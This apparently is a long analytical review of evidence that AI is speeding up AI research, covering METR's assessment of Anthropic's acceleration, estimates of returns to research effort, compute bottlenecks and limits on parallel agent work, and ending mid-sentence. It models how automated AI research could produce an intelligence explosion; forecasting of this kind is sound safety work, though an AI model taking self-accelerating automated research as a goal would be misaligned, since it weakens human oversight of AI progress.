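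METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors also helped in late 2025, so the 80% applies to autumn 2026, not the whole year. METR's staff could draw on interviews, usage data and Anthropic's own estimates of its speed-up, but Anthropic redacted their reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't reconstruct the estimate.

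METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right that AI caused the speedup, AI has nearly doubled one company's pace while still a research tool rather than an automated researcher.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes METR's 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more experiment compute too, since ideas are of little use until someone tests them. In the model Tadepalli uses, research labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't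 resolve this objection, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

Anthropic's researchers also seem to see compute as a limit. One told METR that they were held back only by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the price of chips stays the same as the company uses more of them. If each doubling of experiment compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would have added much less, and AI's share would return to 80%.

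Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, AI indirectly caused the progress those chips made possible. But by Tadepalli's numbers, a shortage of chips for experiments could still remove a large part of the acceleration, even if the AI kept improving.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they could show whether Anthropic's methods had improved as much as its benchmark scores suggest. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, but the public has to trust METR on the most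 important points.

The hidden evidence may not be conclusive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

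Brinsa found a small example of what outsiders can miss. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR saw the private version of the report and calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but readers would have learned more from "about two".

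### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks its implications are much larger than a doubling suggests. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI can double the pace of overall progress only by speeding up researchers much more than twofold.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to grow sixfold a year and training compute fourfold, so that effective compute grew 24-fold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 24 × 24, or 576-fold, a year. Training compute would still grow fourfold, so algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 144-fold instead of sixfold, which takes about 2.8 times as many doublings. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3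 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter about equally and that AI increases only the labour. Doubling labour then makes algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). Making them improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, which is the square of the speedup.

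Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring used to make up for this, but Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary uplift may be about ten. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly than Cotra assumes, or if AI began to contribute only recently, the figure should be closer to the original four to nine.

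The table shows how much the result changes with the assumptions. Each row uses the sixfold and fourfold growth rates from the example, and none accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Assumption | How much faster algorithms improve | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles overall progress | 2.8 times | 7.7 times |
| AI causes 80% of the extra speed in a 1.9-fold pace | 2.3 times | 5.2 times |
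| AI causes 80% of the extra speed in a 1.4-fold pace | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| AI doubles progress, and experiment compute grows in step with labour | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| AI doubles progress, but labour is only a third of research effort | 2.8 times | 21 times |

The productivity gain researchers needed depends most on how much experiment compute grew. If Anthropic expanded compute as fast as AI expanded labour, as Tadepalli thinks it would have wanted to, researchers needed to become less than three times as productive. If compute did not expand and labour matters less than Cotra assumes, they needed to become more than 20 times as productive, which is hard to believe. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a tenfold uplift but does not require one.

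A tenfold uplift would be a drastic change, which Cotra compares to putting every researcher in a time warp where ten days pass for each day outside. Ten people would usually achieve less than one person who is ten times as fast, because they have to coordinate. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift requires that the work still left to people take no more than a tenth of the time the whole job used to take.

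Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. That agrees with the calculation but is open to the same doubts METR (2026) raised about the company's earlier staff survey.

A small experiment suggests a lower figure. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud had participants spend eight hours speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. Each participant worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

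In February, Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. If the two gains multiply, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as productive. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic's internal models are more capable and one coding task can't represent all of research, but it would have to be nearly three times as high to reach ten.

### Discoveries outside the companies

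If AI is making research much faster, the effect should eventually appear in public discoveries. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Cunningham and Rush looked for a change around January in every data series they could find. They found a sharp acceleration in computer security, some in mathematics and no clear change in algorithms.

OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Cunningham and Rush confirmed that AI had found at least 18 of them. Microsoft disclosed flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. But many of the extra flaws were minor, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly. People have also spent heavily on AI searches for flaws, so discoveries could have risen even if each search was no more productive.

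In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a large public archive almost doubled between January and July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined papers on the same archive up to June and found that they did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Famous open problems are a better test. By August, AI had helped solve three from the lists that Cunningham and Rush followed, which they considered weak evidence because such solutions are rare. The evidence is stronger now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of those lists.

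The result for algorithms is more surprising, because an intelligence explosion most needs algorithmic discoveries. Cunningham and Rush followed seven long-running efforts, including the chess program Stockfish, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and methods for compressing text. None clearly sped up. Stockfish had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. AI had made five contributions to the training contest, but they accounted for a fairly small part of the total improvement.

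One of the seven has changed since. The exponent for matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger, and six improvements by people between 2010 and 2024 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. In October, OpenAI's models lowered it by another 0.12, about 50 times as much, to exactly 9/4. In November they proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The advance was remarkable, but it may not make AI cheaper to train because the exponent describes very large matrices.

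Cunningham and Rush also suspect that AI companies are keeping their best algorithms secret. Outsiders may not have had a full chance to match those companies, because Anthropic deliberately limited how much the public version of Fable 5 would help develop frontier models. The flat public series therefore don't contradict METR's result at Anthropic, but they suggest that access to a good public model is not yet enough to speed up algorithmic progress in general.

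### What the forecasts missed

In Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of forecasts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

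Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, would be 32% by the end of the year. Models reached 94% in September.

These errors don't show that progress accelerated, because forecasters could have underestimated a steady pace. Benchmark scores also rise quickly in the middle of their range. If FrontierMath scores rose as steeply with Epoch's index as ARC-AGI scores do, the difference between 32% and 94% would be about 13 index points, or less than a year of progress at the recent rate.

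In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress, measured by growth in effective compute, would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR's estimate for Anthropic rose much of the way to that threshold in about a year, but is still below it. The threshold is just above the top of the estimate's 95% interval. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

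### A faster line or a rising curve

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The table compares compounding acceleration with a one-time increase to a faster, steady pace. Each entry is the total progress since the speed-up began, measured in years at the old pace. In the last column, the pace doubles every year.

| Calendar years | No speed-up | One-time doubling | Continuing acceleration |
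|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 14 |

The two kinds of speed-up look the same after a year, which is about the length of METR's later period. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the slopes of two periods, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising within the second one. Splitting the year in two would not help much, because with evenly spaced models the slope for each half would be about 2.8 times as uncertain. The interval for the whole year runs from 1.5 to 2.8, a width of 1.3, and the interval for each half would be about 3.6 wide. It would be practically impossible to tell a steady 1.9 from a rise from 1.5 to 2.3.

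Epoch AI had the same difficulty with its longer public record. Two straight lines fitted best overall, but several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well on individual measures. The data are good enough to reject a single straight line since 2023. They also favour a second speed-up at Anthropic, though one of METR's alternative analyses puts it at only 1.1. The data can't show whether another speed-up will follow.

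METR's account of the causes makes the past year even harder to interpret. If other factors gave Anthropic a temporary boost in late 2025 and AI then made up for them as they faded, AI's contribution could have grown quickly while the total pace stayed level.

AI would have to keep getting more useful even to hold progress steady at twice its old pace. In the growth model, a tool that stops improving raises the pace only temporarily, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace for several years without faster growth in compute or staff, its progress will look linear on the index, but improving AI will be doing a growing share of the research.

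## Whether research outpaces the rising difficulty of ideas

In most fields that economists have studied, keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found this pattern across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In their best-known example, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

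The chip figures fit an intelligence explosion better than they first appear to. Over roughly 40 years, density doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of density took only about 15% more work than the one before. In the growth model, fully automated research accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, which means that the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. For chips, r is almost 5.

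Chip progress didn't explode, because denser chips don't add chip designers. Companies had to hire people, and their research workforce grew by only about 7% a year. If that workforce had doubled every time chip density doubled, each doubling of density would have taken little more than half as long as the one before.

Other fields look much worse. The value that Almeida and colleagues use for general knowledge in the United States implies that each doubling takes more than eight times as much work as the last, so even a workforce that doubled each time would fall further behind. The chip figure may also be too favourable. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment, and more researchers without more equipment would have achieved less. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only the general knowledge estimate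 rules out an explosion. The possibility of an explosion therefore depends on how fast ideas get harder to find in AI research.

### Estimates from research papers

The values of r that Chan and colleagues use come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, Ho and Whitfill compared existing estimates of how fast software had become more efficient with the number of papers published each year, taken from the public catalogue OpenAlex. They used papers as a stand-in for researchers, which has the advantage of giving productive researchers more weight. They then estimated the values of λ and β that best fit both sets of numbers for each field.

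Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. If no other limit applied, automated research would accelerate in all three fields.

But the estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07, just above the threshold, to 3.21. The other two intervals start well below the threshold, at 0.73 and 0.38. All three cover only uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that papers are a poor measure of research effort or that the growth equation is wrong.

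### Estimates from a company's budget

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort inside OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025, counting chips as well as people. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute made up about two-thirds of research spending and gave it two-thirds of the weight, so their measure of effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, which puts the estimate of r just below 1.

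Most of the gap between this result and the 1.9 for language models seems to come from how research effort is counted. If efficiency tripled every year, an r of 1.9 implies that effort grew only about 1.8-fold a year, much more slowly than OpenAI's staff and chips did.

Counting compute also lowers the returns in another way, because an explosion driven by software alone would add AI researchers but no chips. With labour given a third of the weight, the effective return is only a third of r. Ho and Whitfill apply this adjustment to all their estimates, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

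The same historical data can therefore support an explosion if only researchers matter, or a slowdown if compute matters twice as much as researchers do. The threefold cut is uncertain because nobody knows how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at four AI companies, but the two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

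### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues calculate the 17 months for a tenfold speed-up from the estimates based on papers, without the threefold cut. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. After eight and a half doublings, the growth rate is ten times its starting value.

They round this up to nine doublings. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. At today's rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, nine doublings would take 40 months instead of 17, so progress over the whole period averages a little more than twice today's speed.

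The result depends on AI doing all of the research from the first day, on the effective research population growing in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and on neither experiments nor data holding progress back. It also requires r to stay at about 1.4 while efficiency rises 500-fold on the same chips. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, but it is unclear how far away those limits are.

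The average also hides how much the estimates vary. The table shows what different values of r would mean for fully automated research on fixed compute, starting from today's pace. It sets λ to 1, so twice as many researchers do exactly twice as much work in the same time.

| r | Where it comes from | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
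| 0.38 | Lowest end of the three intervals | 3.1 times as long | Never |
| 0.63 | Language models, after the threefold cut | 1.5 times as long | Never |
| 1.2 | Lowest central estimate | 11% less | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | Highest central estimate | 28% less | 1.2 years |
| 3.2 | Highest end of the three intervals | 38% less | 11 months |

If λ is 1, the average r that Chan and colleagues use gives a tenfold pace in just under two years instead of 17 months. Their λ is surprisingly high, possibly because papers don't reflect all of the growth in research effort, especially in compute. The model would then need a larger exponent to account for the same progress. If so, some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers came from chips.

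### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at research spending instead of papers in their November 2026 post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith, they show that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

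The finding is evidence against the most extreme possibility, in which each discovery makes the next one easier and progress accelerates even with a fixed number of human researchers. But a rising price doesn't show that r is below 1. Suppose a company triples its research spending every year, and each year algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold and the capability index rises by 14 points. The price of a point then triples annually, yet r is about 1.6. The price would stay constant only if the index rose by 42 points the next year and 126 the year after, which would already be an explosion.

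People who expect steady progress and people who expect an intelligence explosion can both accept that ideas are getting harder to find. The rising cost of finding them is a bigger problem for steady progress with human researchers, because a company can't triple its budget every year for long. Automated researchers could ease that problem if they were cheap enough, but research would still require more experiments.

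### Fifteen per cent a point

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people and AI work together. A simplified version of their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × u × s > 1

where u is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and s is how many points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. They set r to 1, because both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They estimate s at 6.5, or about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives a threshold for u of about 15%.

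Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The measured gain of 9% per index point comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the first version of Claude Code in February 2025, with Opus 4.8. The index rose 16 points between the two. If AI provided no uplift at the start and, by the end, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's researchers reported, each point added about 9%.

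This calculation spreads the fourfold gain evenly over the 16 points, but newer models have probably helped more per point. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, the feedback would already have been at the threshold over those nine points.

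On the other hand, the 9% gain is in what people get done, while the 15% threshold applies to total research effort, including experiments. If labour has a third of the weight and compute stays fixed, a fourfold uplift raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point. The feedback would then be about five times too weak, which is the low end of Naam's range. The reported uplift is also probably too high.

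The threshold also depends on r and s. Ho and colleagues' average figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 2.8 index points, not 4.5. The table shows how much each point would have to increase research effort for different values of r.

| r | 2.8 points for each doubling | 4.5 points for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 15% |
| 1.6 | 15% | 10% |
| 1.9 | 13% | 8% |

With the highest central estimate of r and 4.5 points for each doubling, the feedback becomes self-sustaining when research effort rises by 8% a point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. With an r of 1 and 2.8 points for each doubling, the same gain is far too small. The feedback was therefore probably not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026. This conclusion rests mainly on the view that the true gain was well below 9% a point.

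So the answer could still change. In their July note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill list several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whose work counts as research effort. Language models use residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network, an idea that draws heavily on earlier work in computer vision. A count of papers about language would leave out that work. Similarly, OpenAI's staff numbers don't include the academics whose ideas the company used.

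Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at companies. If so, including it would lower the growth of total effort and raise r. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, r is 1 when effort also triples, but 1.6 when effort only doubles. The number of relevant researchers is uncertain enough to change r by that much.

Estimates that divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort also assume that efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues show how the result changes if it doesn't:

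change in the growth rate of efficiency = λ × growth of effort − β × growth of efficiency

The left side of the equation is the proportional change in the growth rate of efficiency. If it is zero, r is exactly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If the growth rate of efficiency has been rising, effort has more than made up for rising difficulty, and the true r is higher than this simple ratio. Suppose efficiency and effort each triple in a year, but the growth rate of efficiency rises by a fifth during that year. The simple ratio is 1, but with λ at 0.6, the full equation gives an r of about 1.4.

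Ho and Whitfill had only average growth rates for software efficiency, so they had to assume a constant pace. They note that reasoning models may have increased it. A few years of data are not enough to measure such a change well.

Uncounted AI labour has the opposite effect, because leaving it out understates research effort and overstates r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their calculation because it was probably still a small part of spending, and because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024. Future estimates will need to include it.

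### Gains that needed bigger models

Historical estimates of r may also include gains that depended on bigger models. The transformer, for example, brought large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Companies improved their algorithms and expanded their compute at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. Suppose both start at 100, so capability is 10,000. If both double, capability rises to 40,000. Researchers who assume that doubling compute only doubles capability will credit better algorithms with the other doubling. But if compute had stayed at 100, doubling algorithmic quality would not have raised capability at all. In this case, the historical r could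 be well above 1 even though automated researchers with no new chips would make no progress.

The real effect is surely weaker than this. Also, past algorithms have favoured large training runs because companies expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that used it well. With a fixed supply of chips, automated researchers could look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers often do now. We can't tell from history how many of those methods are left to find, because the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to look.

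Tracking a fixed level of performance gives a slightly cleaner measure. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. If research effort tripled every year over those years, r would be about 0.85. That is lower than the paper-based estimates for language models, as we would expect if some of the gains depended on scale. But very few people were trying to do this, so the figure could be too low for a company that made small models its priority.

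Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering bad text out of the training data seems to help only once, but companies are just starting to learn how to build good practice tasks for post-training, and AI may be able to design more of them. If past progress came mostly from one-time gains, r will fall as they run out. But if AI can keep producing useful data by itself, better data could add to the feedback instead of limiting it.

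Existing estimates of r also use training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research is equally effective at reducing the cost of running models. The slowest fall in running costs they cite is ninefold per year. If software caused all of that fall and research effort tripled each year, r would be 2. Cheaper hardware caused some of the fall, so the true value is lower, but it may still be higher than the value for training.

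This matters because cheaper AI labour can also speed up training research. In an extension of their model, Cunningham and colleagues show that the two kinds of improvement together can produce self-sustaining acceleration when neither would alone. But the second kind contributes little if AI researchers soon run out of useful things to try.

### Whether human history applies to AI researchers

All these estimates of r are based on research by people. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI labour adds to the same pool of research effort as human labour, so they can apply past returns to future AI. Some evidence suggests that this assumption overrates current models.

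The evidence comes from a METR experiment on a contest to train a small language model quickly. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed, an estimate based on interviews with contributors. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks all the apples it can reach, and then finds few more however long it looks. Adding copies of the same AI would help much less than the growth model predicts, because every copy can reach the same branches.

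But an intelligence explosion would involve better AI as well as more of it, and the next model may find ideas that this one could not. The experiment was a single run of one agent on a problem that people had already worked on for years, so it shows how fast that model runs out of ideas, not how much a better model would find. Human returns to research effort would underestimate AI's returns if AI research contains many problems like matrix multiplication, where OpenAI's models went far beyond years of human work, and overestimate them if it is more like the training contest.

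### Measuring the returns by experiment

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing records, and that experiments would now be more useful. One experiment would separate the effects of algorithms and data by training an old design on new data and a new design on old data. Most historical studies compare published models that differ in both, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If most of the improvement came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely.

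They also suggest giving researchers different compute budgets at random and comparing how much they improve algorithms. This would test the threefold cut. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, a team with a tenth of the usual compute should accomplish about a fifth as much research. If it accomplishes nearly as much as the others, the uncut estimates of r are more accurate.

Another set of experiments would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. If small tests reliably identify the best methods, automated researchers could make progress without many large experiments. Ho and Whitfill warn that testing this at the scale of a frontier model would take as much compute as training one, so only a few companies could do it.

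Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar trial in which teams get random amounts of both labour and compute. They suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents to reduce the cost. This would also measure the returns to AI labour directly instead of relying on human history.

Their simplest suggestion is to ask research managers how much faster they would make progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. The answers would be quick to collect, and managers regularly make decisions about staff and compute. But few have ever doubled one without the other, so they would mostly be guessing, much as Anthropic's staff were when they estimated how much they could do without AI.

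## Compute, parallel work and the tasks left to people

AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so nobody has seen what happens when a research workforce grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same. An automated workforce could grow that way, but its output might not keep up, because testing ideas takes chips, agents can repeat each other's work, people may still do some tasks, and new models take months to train.

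### Experiments that need chips

The harm from a shortage of chips depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Researchers with more time could plan their experiments better and learn more from small ones, or they could soon have nothing to do but wait for results. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company uses σ% more compute for each researcher.

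The table shows how much research output would rise if labour grew and experiment compute stayed fixed, assuming the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the output | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

Whitfill and Wu work out whether each case allows an explosion with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the returns counts, which is why Ho and Whitfill make their threefold cut. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

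The estimate of σ uses figures on staff, pay, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies responded by using so much more of it per researcher that the estimate came out at 2.58. A value that high would make an intelligence explosion possible even with a fixed supply of chips.

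The other version counts experiments the size of a frontier training run. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute in its frontier run. If both grow fourfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before, because each one takes four times as much compute. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. This version put σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

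The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and both estimates have serious problems. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, but σ changed drastically. Poor data is a bigger problem for the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that in every year each company spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Because their research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, the second calculation partly explains compute with itself. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

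The higher estimate also varies, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different method of pricing compute. The 0.89 estimate is below the threshold of 1, but only by about one standard error.

The most important question is whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one frontier-sized experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed advantage of this kind raises the limit on research output but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI would have to keep learning the same things from smaller and smaller tests.

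Eth and Davidson point out in their study for Forethought that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how one known method will scale is easier than telling which of many new methods will still work at full size. For example, the method that Anthropic's agents found in April made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

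Eth and Davidson also suggest that automated researchers could catch bugs before a run, stop uninformative experiments early, and work more on prompts and the software around a model, where changes take little compute to test. Some of these savings are limited, since a company that wastes half its experiment compute can only double the useful amount, even with perfect planning. To account for limited compute, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

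### Dividing the work among millions

The growth model allows for some duplicated work, through λ. But it gives the same gain when a workforce doubles from ten million to twenty million as when it doubles from ten to twenty. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible.

A second factory making the same robots as the first doubles the number of robots produced, but a second research team writing the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. Trammell imagines a surge of engineers joining a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

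In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the labour and other resources available, and the amount that current methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. Anthropic's agent teams are an example, since they let one project use more agents at once. Better methods increase the second quantity, but finding them also takes research.

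We can use the growth model to quantify the three possible outcomes Trammell describes. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the automated workforce, but keeping the same pace takes only 59% more research effort. If the ceiling on useful effort already limits research, the outcome depends on how much the ceiling rises with each doubling of efficiency.

| Rise in the ceiling | Time each doubling takes | Outcome |
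|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% less than the last | An explosion at the usual speed |
| 80% | 7% less than the last | A slower explosion |
| 59% | The same as the last | Steady exponential growth |

If the ceiling rises by less than 59%, progress slows, so an r above 1 does not guarantee an explosion. Trammell thinks that most fields have had too few researchers to reach the ceiling, so history offers little evidence of where it is.

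Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't necessarily finish any of them sooner. Coordination is also difficult, because each of a million agents needs something useful to do and has to learn from the others' results.

Software has large advantages in parallel work, because new copies start with everything the old ones know and can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of one model also share its blind spots, and a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies could eventually train the AIs on a team to think more differently from one another than the people on a human team do. The ceiling applies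 to the number of researchers, so research could still speed up if each of them got smarter.

Trammell doesn't estimate how fast the ceiling rises. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues from experiments with teams of agents that the gains from adding more agents run out quickly. He finds that extra agents mostly add speed and do much less to help a team solve harder problems, and that beyond some number they may not help at all.

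The benefit of running many agents in parallel depends largely on each agent's chance of success. If one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of solving it at least once. If the chance is one in a million, 100 attempts have about a 0.01% chance. If the solution requires an idea the model lacks, more attempts won't help. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same ways, so the actual gains are smaller than these figures.

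According to Naam, OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is weak evidence about teamwork, because agents also use tokens to think for longer, read more and write code, and the number of experiments depends on how many chips are free to run them. But it does show that token counts greatly overstate how much more research a company is doing.

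Naam also compares the gains measured in experiments with those that models of an intelligence explosion assume. One chart covers teams of up to 100 agents, and another extends the curves to a billion. The gap between the curves becomes enormous, but it depends on extrapolating over a ten-million-fold increase in the number of agents. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and will need to revise his conclusions.

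In the preface to the essay, however, Smith notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That suggests swarms can help with very hard problems, at least in mathematics, but we don't know how far a smaller team of the same agents would have got.

Trammell proposes measuring this directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to make a small language model train faster. The results would show how many agents can work in parallel before extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination raises that number.

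### Tasks that AI can't do

By Amdahl's law, people who keep 30% of the work limit the speed-up to 3.3 times. Tadepalli uses a less rigid model, in which plenty of work on some research tasks can partly make up for too little on others. If AI labour were unlimited, research output could rise to

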